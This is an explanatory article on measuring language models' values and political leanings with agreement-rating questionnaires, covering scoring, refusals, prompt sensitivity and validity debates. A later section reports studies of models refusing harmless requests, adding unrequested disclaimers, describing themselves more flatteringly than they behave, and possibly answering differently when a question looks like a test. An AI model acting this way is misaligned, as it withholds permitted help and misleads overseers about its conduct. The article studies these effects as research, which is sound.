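# Agreement ratings as a measure of language models' values

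## How a language model is asked to rate its agreement with a claim

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers turn the model into a chat assistant through a second round of training, called post-training, which gives it a typical manner and, on many subjects, typical positions. People ask these assistants about abortion, immigration and God, and researchers want to know whether the replies lean in some direction.

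One way to measure a language model's values comes from opinion research. The researcher shows the model a contested claim, asks how far it agrees on a scale of, say, 1 to 9, and records the answer as an agreement rating. A short script can collect thousands of ratings in an afternoon, and they are easy to compare between models, between languages and with people's answers. Researchers disagree about what the ratings mean, and much of the disagreement comes from small decisions about how to collect them.

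### Likert's scale

In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Thurstone measured attitudes by first having judges place each statement on a line from unfavourable to favourable. A respondent's score was the median position of the statements he agreed with. In 1932 another American psychologist, Rensis Likert, stopped using judges. His respondents rated every statement from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), and their score was the sum of their ratings. One statement with its ordered answers is now called a Likert item. Strictly, a Likert scale is the whole set of items, though most people use the name for the row of answers.

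Two years later, in *A Simple and Reliable Method of Scoring the Thurstone Attitude Scales*, Likert, Roslow and Murphy tried the new scoring on ten attitude scales with thirteen groups of male students. They first decided which end of the attitude would count as high. Strong agreement scored 5 on a statement that favoured that end and 1 on a statement against it, which is called a reverse-keyed item. They dropped some statements because it was unclear which answer should score 5. For example, a pacifist and a militarist could both disagree that compulsory military training should be "reduced but not eliminated". They also compared the quarter of respondents with the highest totals to the quarter with the lowest, since a statement that both groups answered alike was of no use. Likert's scoring gave more consistent results than Thurstone's on every scale and in every group when the number of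 items was equal.

Questionnaires use many statements because the answer to any one depends not only on the attitude being measured but also on incidental things, such as an odd word or a passing association. Over many statements, these incidental effects partly cancel, while the effect of the attitude adds up. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Likert and his colleagues used for combining two forms of a test, shows how much reliability improves. If any two items correlate at *r*, the sum of *n* such items has a reliability of *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). At *r* = 0.2, one item has a reliability of only 0.2, but twenty together reach 0.83. The formula assumes that the items' errors are independent. If all the items share a fault, such as inviting a yes, adding more of them adds to the bias, which is why questionnaires mix in reverse-keyed items.

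### The first surveys of models

Researchers began giving such questionnaires to language models in 2022. *ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lists 22 earlier studies of models' psychological traits or their understanding of them. Five date from 2022, and most used a single questionnaire.

In *Who is GPT-3?* (2022), Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the HEXACO, a questionnaire on six personality traits, and the Human Values Scale, on which respondents rate how much they resemble a described person. The personality scores were similar to those of human samples. The value scores were similar only when the prompt included the model's earlier answers, which the researchers called a response memory. Even then, according to *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), the ratings tended to be more extreme than people's. A model has access only to the text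 in its prompt, so a researcher must choose between asking each item separately and including the earlier answers. If the earlier answers are included, some of the coherence may come from the model continuing a pattern in them.

Researchers soon turned from studying the model's own character to studying whose answers it resembles. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans to compare nine models with 60 demographic groups. Models post-trained on human feedback answered more like liberal, educated and wealthy respondents than models without this training did. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, made a similar comparison across countries, using 2,556 questions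 from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. The one model tested answered most like people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Neither study depends on the idea that a model holds opinions, and Santurkar and colleagues expressly reject it, arguing that the answers reflect the people who shaped the model.

Other researchers looked for political bias using the Political Compass Test, a web quiz that turns agreement with a list of propositions into a position on an economic and a social axis. According to Santurkar and colleagues, Hartmann and colleagues (2023) found left-leaning views this way.

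### From a claim to a number

The first step is to choose the claims. Existing surveys provide wording that experts have tested and human answers for comparison, but a researcher who wants to cover other subjects has to write new items. For *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (2025), Kour, Nakash and colleagues at IBM wrote questions with the help of a language model and edited them by hand, ending up with 12 to 38 questions on each of 20 topics.

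The researcher then writes a prompt containing the claim, the question, the scale and an instruction about the form of the answer. The scale needs labels, because a low number could mean either agreement or disagreement. *Can ChatGPT Assess Human Personalities?* (2023) used a scale from 1 for "Agree" to 7 for "Disagree", the reverse of almost all others. The researcher also has to decide whether to include a midpoint. One of the Pew questions that Durmus and colleagues used has two degrees of agreement, two of disagreement and a "Don't know". A World Values Survey question in the same collection adds "Neither agree nor disagree". Without a midpoint, a model can't give a balanced answer and has to lean slightly to one side or not answer. Many researchers also rule out non-answers with a forced-choice prompt, an instruction that the model must pick one of the options.

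The prompt may ask for a number alone or for a number with an explanation. If it asks for both, the order matters, because the model writes from left to right and the number can depend on the written explanation only if the explanation comes first. Kour and colleagues tried three versions. In one, the model gave only the letter of its answer; in another, it reasoned before answering; and in the third, it was shown its own reasoning and answer and could reconsider.

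A program then has to find the answer in the reply. Kour and colleagues asked the model to put the letter between two tags, and showed it two sample questions from unrelated fields so that it could copy the format. For most of their ten models, fewer than 7% of the replies were unusable. But *On the Psychology of GPT-4* (2024) reports that only eight of 150 attempts to get a HEXACO result from OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeded. At one of the three settings, only one attempt succeeded, so there was no way to tell how much the model's scores varied.

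Refusals are harder to deal with than garbled replies because a refusal may be informative. Post-training often teaches a model to deny that it has views, and Ren and colleagues describe "As an AI" replies as the likely response to rating questions. Instead of asking for ratings, they reword each statement as a request for advice, let the model answer freely, and have GPT-4 Turbo score the reply from 0 for no to 10 for yes. Researchers who keep the ratings must decide how to count refusals. Santurkar and colleagues leave them out of the score and compare the refusal rates of models and people separately. Kour and colleagues offer "Refused" as an option on every question. When they measure how strongly a model takes sides, on a line from −1 to 1, a refusal counts as 0, the same as a neutral answer. When they measure stability, a refusal counts as 0.5*i*, where *i* is the imaginary unit, which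 places it off the line, half a unit from neutral and about 1.1 units from either extreme.

How an analyst handles refusals can change the reported rating substantially. If a model refuses four times out of five and answers 9 the fifth time, an analyst who drops the refusals reports a rating of 9, while one who counts each refusal as a 5 reports 5.8. A reader could tell what happened only if the refusal rate were printed next to the score.

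Most researchers also ask each question several times, since the model usually picks its tokens with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how much. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so a repeat should give the same answer; higher settings let less likely tokens through. *Who is GPT-3?* tried several temperatures. According to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023), at higher temperatures GPT-3 scored higher on anxiety, and its value ratings varied substantially. Ren and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0. Kour and colleagues kept each model's default, reasoning that ordinary users use the model that way, and asked each question five times. *RealBehavior* (2023) describes one run at 0 and four repeats at each of four higher temperatures, with a vote among the repeats to decide the answer. Voting and averaging can give different results.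 For example, the ratings 2, 2, 2, 8 and 9 give 2 by vote and 4.6 by averaging.

### Two ways to compute the score

The ordinary score is the mean of the sampled answers: add up the ratings from *n* runs and divide by *n*. The other method skips the sampling. At the point where the number is due, the program has already computed a probability for every token, including the tokens "1" to "9". The researcher reads off those nine probabilities, rescales them so that they add up to 1, and forms the probability-weighted mean

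Σ *k* · *p*(*k*), summed over the scale points *k* = 1, …, 9.

One query can then replace many. The method requires access to the probabilities, which some companies do not provide, and it works only with prompts that ask for the number first. If an explanation precedes the number, the probabilities depend on that particular explanation, and the researcher has to sample repeatedly again. Rescaling can also hide a likely refusal. If nine tenths of the probability lay on words that open a refusal, the remaining tenth would still be rescaled to look like a firm opinion.

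Santurkar and colleagues read their models in this way, using the letters of the answer options in place of digits. They kept the whole distribution instead of reducing it to a mean, which would be the same for a model that splits evenly between 1 and 9 as for one that always prints 5. They then measured how much probability would have to move, and across how many steps of the scale, to match the distribution of human answers. Durmus and colleagues also kept the distribution, and one of their questions shows a difference that a mean would have hidden. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, people within each country disagreed, but the model's answers barely reflected this. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

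An invented example puts the steps together. The claim is "Cities should ban private cars from their centres", and the scale runs from 1 (strongly disagree) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (strongly agree). After five runs, the researcher reverses the claim to "Cities should allow private cars in their centres" and makes five more. High numbers now count against a ban, so each rating has to be flipped: subtract it from 10, which is the sum of the two ends of the scale. (On a scale of 1 to 5 one would subtract from 6.)

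| Claim | Five ratings | Mean | Score in favour of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars | 7, 7, 6, 8, 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Allow cars | 5, 4, 5, 4, 4 | 4.4 | 10 − 4.4 = 5.6 |
| Combined | | | 6.3 |

A consistent respondent would have the same score in both rows. The gap of 1.4 may come from acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. If acquiescence adds the same amount *a* to every rating, and *t* is the rating without it, then *t* + *a* = 7.0 and (10 − *t*) + *a* = 4.4. This gives *a* = 0.7 and *t* = 6.3, which is the combined score. Averaging the two rows therefore removes the effect of acquiescence, but only if the effect is equally strong in both ratings and the second claim is the opposite of the first.

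The researcher may also be able to see the model's probabilities for the first claim, for example 0.2 for a 6, 0.5 for a 7, 0.2 for an 8 and 0.1 for a 9. The probability-weighted mean is then 7.2. The average of five random draws from that distribution typically differs from 7.2 by about 0.4, so the 7.0 in the table is unsurprising, and a difference of 0.2 between two models tested this way could easily be due to chance.

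### Sträter's twenty languages

*LLM Values* (Sträter, 2024), a small project, illustrates the whole method and most of its problems. Sträter had four weeks for it as a participant in an AI alignment course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, and was runner-up for a prize for interactive work. The aim was to find out how much a model's ethics, values and beliefs depend on the language of the prompt, and whether numerical ratings work at all as a way of measuring this.

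Sträter asked four models, all since replaced by newer ones, to rate their agreement with controversial claims in 20 languages. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Mistral Large, and Anthropic's Claude Opus. The scale ran from 1 ("not at all") through 5 ("neutral") to 9 ("strongly agree"). These labels are a little lopsided because a respondent with no view on a claim does not agree with it at all, and so could justify a 1 as well as a 5.

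How well the method worked depended on the model. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude Opus handled the task well. With GPT-3.5, Sträter often could not retrieve a rating, or found that the rating contradicted the accompanying explanation. Contradictory ratings are more worrying, because a missing rating leaves a visible gap in the data, while a wrong one goes into the average unnoticed. Sträter caught the contradictions only because the prompt had also asked for an explanation.

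The language of the prompt affected the ratings, though how much depended on the model and the question. GPT-4o and Claude Opus were relatively consistent across languages and seldom took strong positions, while Mistral Large and GPT-3.5 were less consistent and more assertive. Overall, the ratings leaned towards left and liberal opinions. This fits what Santurkar and colleagues had found in older models using American poll questions, so Sträter's choice of claims is less likely to be the only cause of the lean.

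The models declined to rate some claims about politics, religion or personal matters, Claude Opus most often and GPT-3.5 least. They did so mostly when the prompt was in English, and much less in rarer languages. This interferes with the comparison between languages that the project was meant to make. If a model declines the most heated claims in English but rates them in Icelandic, its English average covers only the milder claims. The two averages can then differ even if the model gives the same rating in both languages to every claim it rates in both. A safer comparison would use only the claims that were rated in every language, but it would lose the controversial ones.

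Finally, Sträter found that the more disputed a question was in the culture of a language, the more often the models refused to answer it in that language, and the more their ratings varied when they did answer. This suggests that the spread of a model's ratings contains information that averages leave out. Sträter described all these results as tendencies, without saying how large they were, but put the code and an interactive site online so that others could check them.

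### Reliability and validity

Two terms from psychology, reliability and validity, help to classify problems with these ratings. Reliability is how consistent the results are across repeated measurements, or across items meant to measure the same thing. Validity is how far the evidence supports the interpretation of the score.

Kour and colleagues compute the repetition kind directly. They take every pair among the five answers to a question, average the distances between them, divide by the length of the scale and subtract the result from 1. The five ratings for the car ban come out at 0.90 on this formula. Their ten models scored between 0.89 and 0.99 when they answered directly. After a chance to reconsider, the range was 0.82 to 0.93, with a drop in nine of the ten, so further thought made the answers less repeatable. (At temperature 0 the figure should be close to 1 for any model, which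 says more about the setting than about the answers.)

A model can give the same answer each time a question is repeated and still answer related questions inconsistently. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, gave the same answer to the same question nearly every time, and its repetition score of 0.99 was the best of the ten models. But it had the worst score, 0.36, on an index of how consistent a model's answers are across different questions on one topic. The index somewhat penalizes models that use the ends of the rating scale, because their answers can spread further apart, and Llama 3.3 70B used the ends more than any other model. Still, someone who asked it only one question per topic, five times each, would have been too confident about its views.

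Reliable ratings may still not be valid. A model that printed 5 in reply to every claim would be perfectly reliable on both counts, but its ratings would not measure its views on abortion or cars. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their survey questions have limited validity for models, because the designers wrote them for people. The combined 6.3 on car bans could come from a leaning that also affects the advice a model gives to a town planner, or from a habit that appears only in questionnaires. Running the same prompt another hundred times would make the 6.3 more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

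## Three views of what an agreement rating shows

Researchers interpret a result such as the 6.3 for car bans in three main ways. On the measurement view, the rating measures a leaning in the model, with some error, as a poll answer does for a voter. On the artefact view, the rating is a product of the question, and a different question could easily have produced a different rating. On the self-description view, the rating is stable and does reflect how the model presents itself, but this may have little to do with what the model does.

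### What "value" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "value". It can mean a model's tendency to do one thing rather than another on a certain kind of task, its ranking of outcomes from better to worse, or a position it endorses when asked.

A model can favour a policy in one of these senses of "value" and not in the other two. Suppose a model rates the car ban at 6.3 and also supports it in conversation. But when a town planner asks for a traffic scheme, the model's draft keeps every car park, and when a researcher offers it pairs of outcomes, it regularly picks shorter journeys over cleaner air.

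An agreement rating directly records only the position a model endorses. Ranking the model's preferences takes more data, because a ranking covers trade-offs. Ratings of 7 for clean air and 6 for short journeys do not show which the model would pick if a city could have only one of them. A ranking should also be consistent, so a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for such rankings by having models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria.

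To establish that a model has a disposition, researchers have to look at what it does. Some critics of ethical tests for models prefer to speak of "habits" rather than "values", meaning what a model tends to do in a particular context. "Values" suggests a general principle behind the behavior, and they think the tests have not shown one.

### The rating as a measurement

The most careful case for the measurement view is about personality rather than politics. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that people's language carries information about their personality. Models learn from enormous amounts of this language, so their own text should show similar patterns, and a questionnaire may be able to detect them. Researchers can then test whether it does with the usual methods of psychometrics, the science of building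 and checking psychological tests.

Serapio-García and colleagues call trait scores valid only if they meet several conditions. Answers to items about the same trait must be consistent with each other. The scores must agree with those from a second questionnaire about that trait, and agree clearly less with scores for other traits. They must also relate to scores on tests of other characteristics at least as strongly as they do in people. The researchers conclude only that scores from some of their 18 models, with particular prompts, are valid. They found better evidence for larger models and for those trained to follow instructions.

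The measurement view does not require every single answer to be trustworthy. Suppose that a rating is the sum of the model's leaning, an effect of the wording and some chance variation from sampling. If wording effects have a standard deviation of σ<sub>w</sub> and sampling adds σ<sub>s</sub>, then the average over *m* wordings, with *n* runs of each, has a standard error of

√(σ<sub>w</sub>² / *m* + σ<sub>s</sub>² / (*mn*)).

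If σ<sub>w</sub> is 1 point and σ<sub>s</sub> is half a point, a hundred runs of one wording leave a standard error of 1.00, nearly all of it from the wording. Splitting the hundred runs evenly across ten wordings reduces it to 0.32. But as with questionnaire items, averaging does not remove an error that all the wordings share, such as the effect of forbidding a neutral answer.

One answer to this worry is to use many different tests. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, ten times each, adding a randomly chosen introduction and ending to every question. Most models scored left of centre on most of the tests. When a chat model retook a test, its scores typically varied by about 7% of their mean. On the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, where the models averaged −3.7 on a scale from −10 to 10, that would be about a quarter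 of a point. Random answers scored close to the centre, so choosing options blindly would not have made a model look left-wing. Rozado finds it noteworthy that models from so many organisations lean the same way.

The 11 tests are not fully independent, since four of them come from one website. The Nolan Test, unlike the others, classed most of the models as centrists. Rozado could not explain this result and thought it called for more work on the validity of the tests.

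Rozado also accepts that making a model choose from fixed answers is artificial. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) therefore adds three methods that use free text. They compare the models' phrases with those of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, classify the models' policy recommendations, and score how warmly the models write about politicians and other public figures. By all three methods, chat models on the whole lean left, as they do on the tests.

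This is good evidence about chat models as a group but weaker evidence about any one of them. Even if every model leans left by every method, which model leans furthest can depend on the method, and someone choosing between two models needs to know which leans further.

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, rely on Rozado's finding to defend their use of the Political Compass Test. They also argue that free text would have been impractical for a study that collected more than 260 million answers. But they concede that fixed answers leave out much of what a model might say on a subject, and they describe political scores as products of an interaction rather than fixed properties of a model. The test may still be good enough for their purposes, because they mostly compare the same model's scores under different prompts, and any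 bias that the test adds equally to both scores cancels out.

The measurement view would be hard to defend if, even after averaging, switching between equivalent wordings changed a model's score as much as switching to a different model does, or if the ratings did not match other measures of the same leaning.

### The rating as a product of the question

The artefact view starts from how models respond when nobody forces them to choose. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models and found that they commonly argued both sides or replied that, as AIs, they had no opinions. Researchers therefore add a forced-choice prompt, and many models then pick an option. Röttger and colleagues object that this replaces the behaviour the researchers wanted to study with a different one. If a model takes a side only under pressure, that is poor evidence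 of where it stands without pressure. Neutrality is a good position on many questions, but the Political Compass Test has no midpoint and counts neutral answers as invalid.

Röttger and colleagues recommend making local claims instead of global ones. "Model M is left-wing" is a global claim, because it covers every setting, including those nobody has tested. "Model M mostly chose the left-wing option when a researcher asked it, in English, to pick one of four answers to these 62 propositions" is a local claim. It is safe but not very interesting, since few people use chatbots to fill in questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose testing models in the settings that cause concern, such as when a user wants help with an opinion piece. Free-text answers gave them somewhat steadier results than multiple choice, but they warn against basing global claims on either.

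Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, identify three assumptions behind global claims about cultural alignment, which is how closely a model's answers match the outlook of a particular culture. Researchers in this field assume stability, meaning that trivial changes to the questionnaire should not change the conclusion. They also assume extrapolability, meaning that a model that answers like Japanese respondents on some issues will do so on others. Those who use models as stand-ins for people assume steerability, meaning that a prompt can reliably make a model answer as a member of a given culture would. Khan and colleagues conclude from their experiments that none of the three assumptions holds in general.

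They also return to the choices between lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. When Khan and colleagues offered "No preference" as an option, the model chose it every time. An indifferent model that has to choose may break ties in a regular way, for example by picking the country that appears more often in its training text, and the result will look like a preference.

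This example is less decisive than it seems. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, and without the neutral option the model still favored some countries over others, so it was not just picking whichever came first. A defender of the measurement view could call this a weak preference that the neutral option hides, as when a guest says either slice is fine but always takes the larger one. How much such a preference matters depends on whether the model ever has to choose outside a test, with no way to treat the two sides equally.

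Rozado can answer the "spinning arrow" in Röttger and colleagues' title by pointing out that the arrow keeps pointing the same way across retakes, models and tests. Röttger and colleagues' own experiment gives this reply some support. The two models whose overall position they mapped moved around a good deal but stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. The direction in which a model leans may therefore be more robust than how far it leans. The direction is enough to support a claim like "most chat models lean left", but not to rank models or track a small change between two versions.

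Supporters of the artefact view concede that people's answers also depend on wording, though Röttger and colleagues judge models to be far less stable. They found that models gave the same answer to some propositions however the prompt was worded, and they expect more thorough post-training to make future models more consistent. Khan and colleagues do not consider surveys of models "fundamentally invalid" and allow that their three assumptions may hold in narrow cases. The artefact view would be wrong about a model that took the same position with and without a forced-choice prompt, in both ratings and free text, and on related subjects the questionnaire left out.

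### One model, many characters

To say that a model has a position, forced or not, assumes that there is a single respondent to hold it. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds question this assumption in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), and Röttger and colleagues take up their argument. Before post-training, a model has learned to continue text by all sorts of people. A prompt narrows down who might be speaking but usually leaves many possibilities, and the model can continue as any of them. Shanahan and colleagues therefore describe a chatbot built on such a model as a role-player, or as many possible characters at once. On this view, asking the chatbot for its opinion on abortion may produce the opinion of only one of those characters.

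If they are right, each prompt calls up a slightly different character, and averaging over prompts gives the mean of these characters' opinions, which may not be the view of any one of them. The spread of the ratings would then be a finding in its own right, whereas the measurement view treats it as error around a true value.

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that post-training weakens the argument. Developers train an assistant towards one character with default positions, so it makes sense to ask what those defaults are. Röttger and colleagues place the models they tested somewhere between having a single stable character and having an unlimited number of characters.

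Bernardelle and colleagues had seven models answer the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented characters, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Most of the results fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. The smaller models covered between 14% and 35% of the chart and the larger ones up to 49%. Adding the label "right-authoritarian" to the descriptions moved every model in that direction. These models therefore seem to have a default position but can also move far from it. Some of the clustering may come from the characters, which are not a sample of any real population and include a community group fighting the privatisation of water.

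The many-characters argument also applies to the evidence from Serapio-García and colleagues. To calculate correlations within one model, they needed its answers to vary, so they told it to answer as people with various short biographies, such as someone who likes to remodel homes. Their checks therefore show more about how coherently a model can play many different people than about the assistant's character when nobody has assigned it a role.

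### The rating as a self-description

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, agrees with the measurement view that models describe themselves consistently and differently from one another, but a consistent description may still be false. Earlier researchers had found that models' questionnaire scores did not match their behaviour, but this could have been because the questionnaires asked about human traits, on which chatbots may not differ. Contreras ruled out this explanation by writing items about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The scores were very reliable, but except for wordiness, they had almost no relation to how people rated the same models' replies.

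Contreras suggests that post-training teaches a model to describe itself as a helpful and careful assistant without making this description match how it handles tasks. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, offer a similar explanation, that models read a great deal about AI assistants during training but are not rewarded for keeping track of their own tendencies. They also doubt that these descriptions reveal much about the individual model. They asked models how they would behave in various situations, then how "capable AI agents in general" would behave. Answers to the general question predicted a model's behaviour just as well, and asking the model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering. On this account, a model's self-description is closer to a flattering description of AI assistants in general than to an account of that particular model.

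Contreras found distinct self-descriptions and Blandfort and Pawar found generic ones, but these findings don't necessarily conflict because the studies measured different things. Contreras compared models on the overall level of a trait, such as how cautious they say they are. Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked whether a model can tell in which situations it is more likely to misbehave. Two models could claim different levels of caution and still share the same general idea of when assistants misbehave.

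Those who prefer to speak of habits also argue that a model may answer a moral question differently when it looks like a test. Knowing that a physics problem is an exam question does not help a student solve it, but someone who knows that a moral dilemma is a test may well answer it differently. Training rewards replies that graders like, and a contested claim followed by a scale from 1 to 9 looks very much like a test. A model could learn which positions graders approve of in that setting without acting on them in a long task where the moral question is one detail among hundreds.

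The self-description view also has gaps. Contreras allows that questionnaires may call up a "survey-taking" character, in which case the mismatch would be between two formats, as the artefact view holds. Blandfort and Pawar cite several studies in which stated preferences did predict behaviour in particular settings. More importantly, both studies asked models about their own conduct, not about contested claims. Applying their conclusions to the 6.3 for car bans requires assuming that a model's political positions are part of the same self-presentation. This is plausible because post-training shapes both, but neither study tested it.

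Ratings would count against this view if they predicted behaviour better than a suitable baseline. Nearly all assistants behave alike in many situations, so a model's ratings can predict its behaviour without containing anything specific to that model. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compare a model's statements about itself with its statements about AI agents in general and with other models' statements about themselves. A model's statements about itself are evidence of self-knowledge only if they predict its behaviour better than both.

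### Two accounts of validity

Whether these ratings are valid also depends on what validity is, and psychologists have two accounts of it. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, say that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid by this definition because temperature exists and changes in it make the liquid expand or contract. McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, points out that no device can measure an attribute that does not exist.

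This account is demanding, but models are easier to test against it than people are, because a researcher can try to change the attribute and see whether the scores change too. Rozado did something close to this by fine-tuning (further training) one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on left-leaning magazines and books and another on right-leaning ones. Their test scores moved in the intended directions. But the training text also included slanted answers to political questions, so the models may have learned only how to answer such questions. A broader change is more likely given Rozado's later finding that both versions also leaned the intended way in free text, though the right-wing version's choice of phrases did so only slightly.

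On the causal account, whether a rating is valid depends on what the researcher means by "value". If a value is a position the model endorses when asked, the attribute is very close to the test itself, and the rating has a good chance of being valid as long as the position does not change with the wording. If a value is a disposition to act, the rating is valid only if the same disposition produces both the ratings and the conduct. The self-description view denies that this condition holds for many traits, and the many-characters argument casts doubt on whether there is a single attribute at all.

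The rival account is the official one in educational and psychological testing. The profession's *Standards*, quoted in *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021), define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Validity therefore belongs to an interpretation rather than to the test itself, and the same score can support one conclusion but not another. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommends writing out the whole argument from the answers to the conclusion and checking each assumption in it.

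An argument based on the 6.3 might make five claims: (1) the ten ratings show what the model usually answers to these two prompts; (2) it would answer much the same to other wordings; (3) it would take the same side in an essay; (4) it would favour fewer cars when helping a town planner; and (5) a council that wants neutral advice should therefore use a different model. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the evidence for the first does not support the fourth. The fifth is about what to do, and Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that such uses need a separate justification. Even if the rating means what it seems to mean, the council still has to consider the alternatives.

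This account is more favourable to agreement ratings because it lets researchers claim less. The local claims that Röttger and colleagues recommend go no further than the first or second sentence. Contreras similarly limits the new questionnaire's purpose, releasing it to study how models describe themselves, not to predict their behaviour.

When Blandfort and Pawar gave models the exact test questions, other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour better than its own answers did. If the aim is to forecast behaviour, the official account allows the other models' answers to count as valid evidence about that model, but on Borsboom and colleagues' account they cannot be a measurement of it, because nothing in that model caused them.

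### Five questions that divide the views

Stability alone cannot decide between the measurement view and the self-description view, since both imply that ratings will be stable. They differ mainly in what they imply about behaviour. Stable ratings would count most against the artefact view, which implies that small changes in the question will change the rating.

| Question | Measurement view | Artefact view | Self-description view |
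|---|---|---|---|
| Do ratings stay the same when the wording or language changes? | Yes, after averaging over prompts | Often not | Largely yes |
| Do they match the model's own explanations? | Yes, because one leaning produces both | Only if the prompt ties them together | Yes, but both may be self-presentation |
| Do they agree with other measures of the same value? | Yes, including measures based on free text | Only when the settings are similar | With other self-reports more than with observed conduct |
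| Do scales made for people suit models? | Yes, for capable models that pass the checks | There is no reason to assume so | Perhaps not, but better scales would not close the gap with conduct |
| Do ratings predict behaviour? | Yes | Only in settings much like the test | Little, and no better than a generic forecast |

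## Whether ratings stay the same when the question or language changes

A rating that measures a leaning in the model should stay roughly the same when a researcher changes the question but not the claim. The artefact view implies that it often will not. In the first large tests, in 2023, ratings were unstable. More recent models give much steadier answers to reworded questions, but asking in a different language still changes their ratings, sometimes by enough to change which of two models looks further left.

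### What can change while the claim stays the same

A researcher can vary at least eight things without touching the claim about banning cars.

| What changes | Example | How it can move the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "forbid" or "not allow" | Phrases with the same meaning can have different associations |
| Order of options | "Strongly agree" first or last | The model may favour a place in the list |
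| Labels | Letters, numbers or full phrases | The model may favour a letter or a number |
| Number of points | 5 or 9 | A mild view may have no exact match on the shorter scale |
| Midpoint | With or without "Neutral" | Without it, a neutral model has to lean |
| Direction | 9 for agreement or for disagreement | The model may follow the usual direction and overlook the instruction |
| Repetition | The same prompt again | The model picks its tokens partly at random |
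| Language | English or Spanish | Training text differs between languages, and few translations are exact |

Very small changes to a question or its answer options can affect a model's answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which used questions from the World Values Survey, reports that models sometimes answered differently depending on whether "God" was capitalised or "organisation" was spelled with an *s*. Models also preferred some labels to others with nearly the same meaning. They chose "somewhat important" more readily than "moderately important", and tended to avoid "rather important" whatever the question. A minus sign may also have an effect. Scales from −1 to 1 and from 1 to 3 have the same number of points, but according to *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), the sign changes what respondents take the ends of the scale to mean.

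Removing the midpoint of a rating scale forces a neutral answer to change. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, neutral is 0.5 on a five-point version, but the nearest answers on a four-point version are 0.33 and 0.67, so a neutral model's rating has to move by 0.17.

Changing the answer format can also reverse which way a model leans. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which three OpenAI models judged the claim that one business model is better than another, 20 times in each of three formats: yes or no, a five-point scale, and a probability from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini nearly always answered "No" in the first format but leaned towards yes in the other two. Another of the models, o4-mini, was fairly consistent.

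### How to measure a shift

The simplest measure is how much the ratings vary when the same prompt is repeated, usually given as a standard deviation. To compare two versions of a questionnaire, a researcher can use the mean absolute shift, which is the absolute difference between a claim's average ratings in the two versions, averaged over all claims. A third measure is the share of claims whose rating crosses the midpoint between agreement and disagreement.

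An invented example on a scale of 1 to 9 shows why the choice matters:

| Claim | First wording | Second wording | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars from city centres | 7.0 | 6.2 | −0.8 |
| Subsidise trains | 8.0 | 8.4 | +0.4 |
| Lower the motorway speed limit | 5.6 | 4.6 | −1.0 |
| Charge residents for parking | 4.0 | 4.8 | +0.8 |
| Build more cycle lanes | 7.4 | 8.0 | +0.6 |

The shifts add up to zero, so the model's overall score is the same with both wordings. But the mean absolute shift is 0.72, and the model changes sides on one of the five claims, the one about the speed limit. The wording therefore matters to someone who wants to quote the model's position on speed limits, but not to someone who needs only the overall score.

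Some of the 0.72 shift would appear even if the wording had no effect, because ratings vary between runs. If single ratings have a standard deviation of *s*, two averages of *n* runs each from the same prompt differ by about 2*s*/√(π*n*) on average. For the car ban probabilities given earlier, *s* is 0.87, so the expected difference with five runs is 0.44. A shift that isn't clearly larger than this is little evidence that the wording mattered.

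The share of changed sides also has a weakness, because it depends on how many ratings started near the midpoint. A model that gives mostly mild answers will change sides often, even if its ratings barely move.

### Repeating the same prompt

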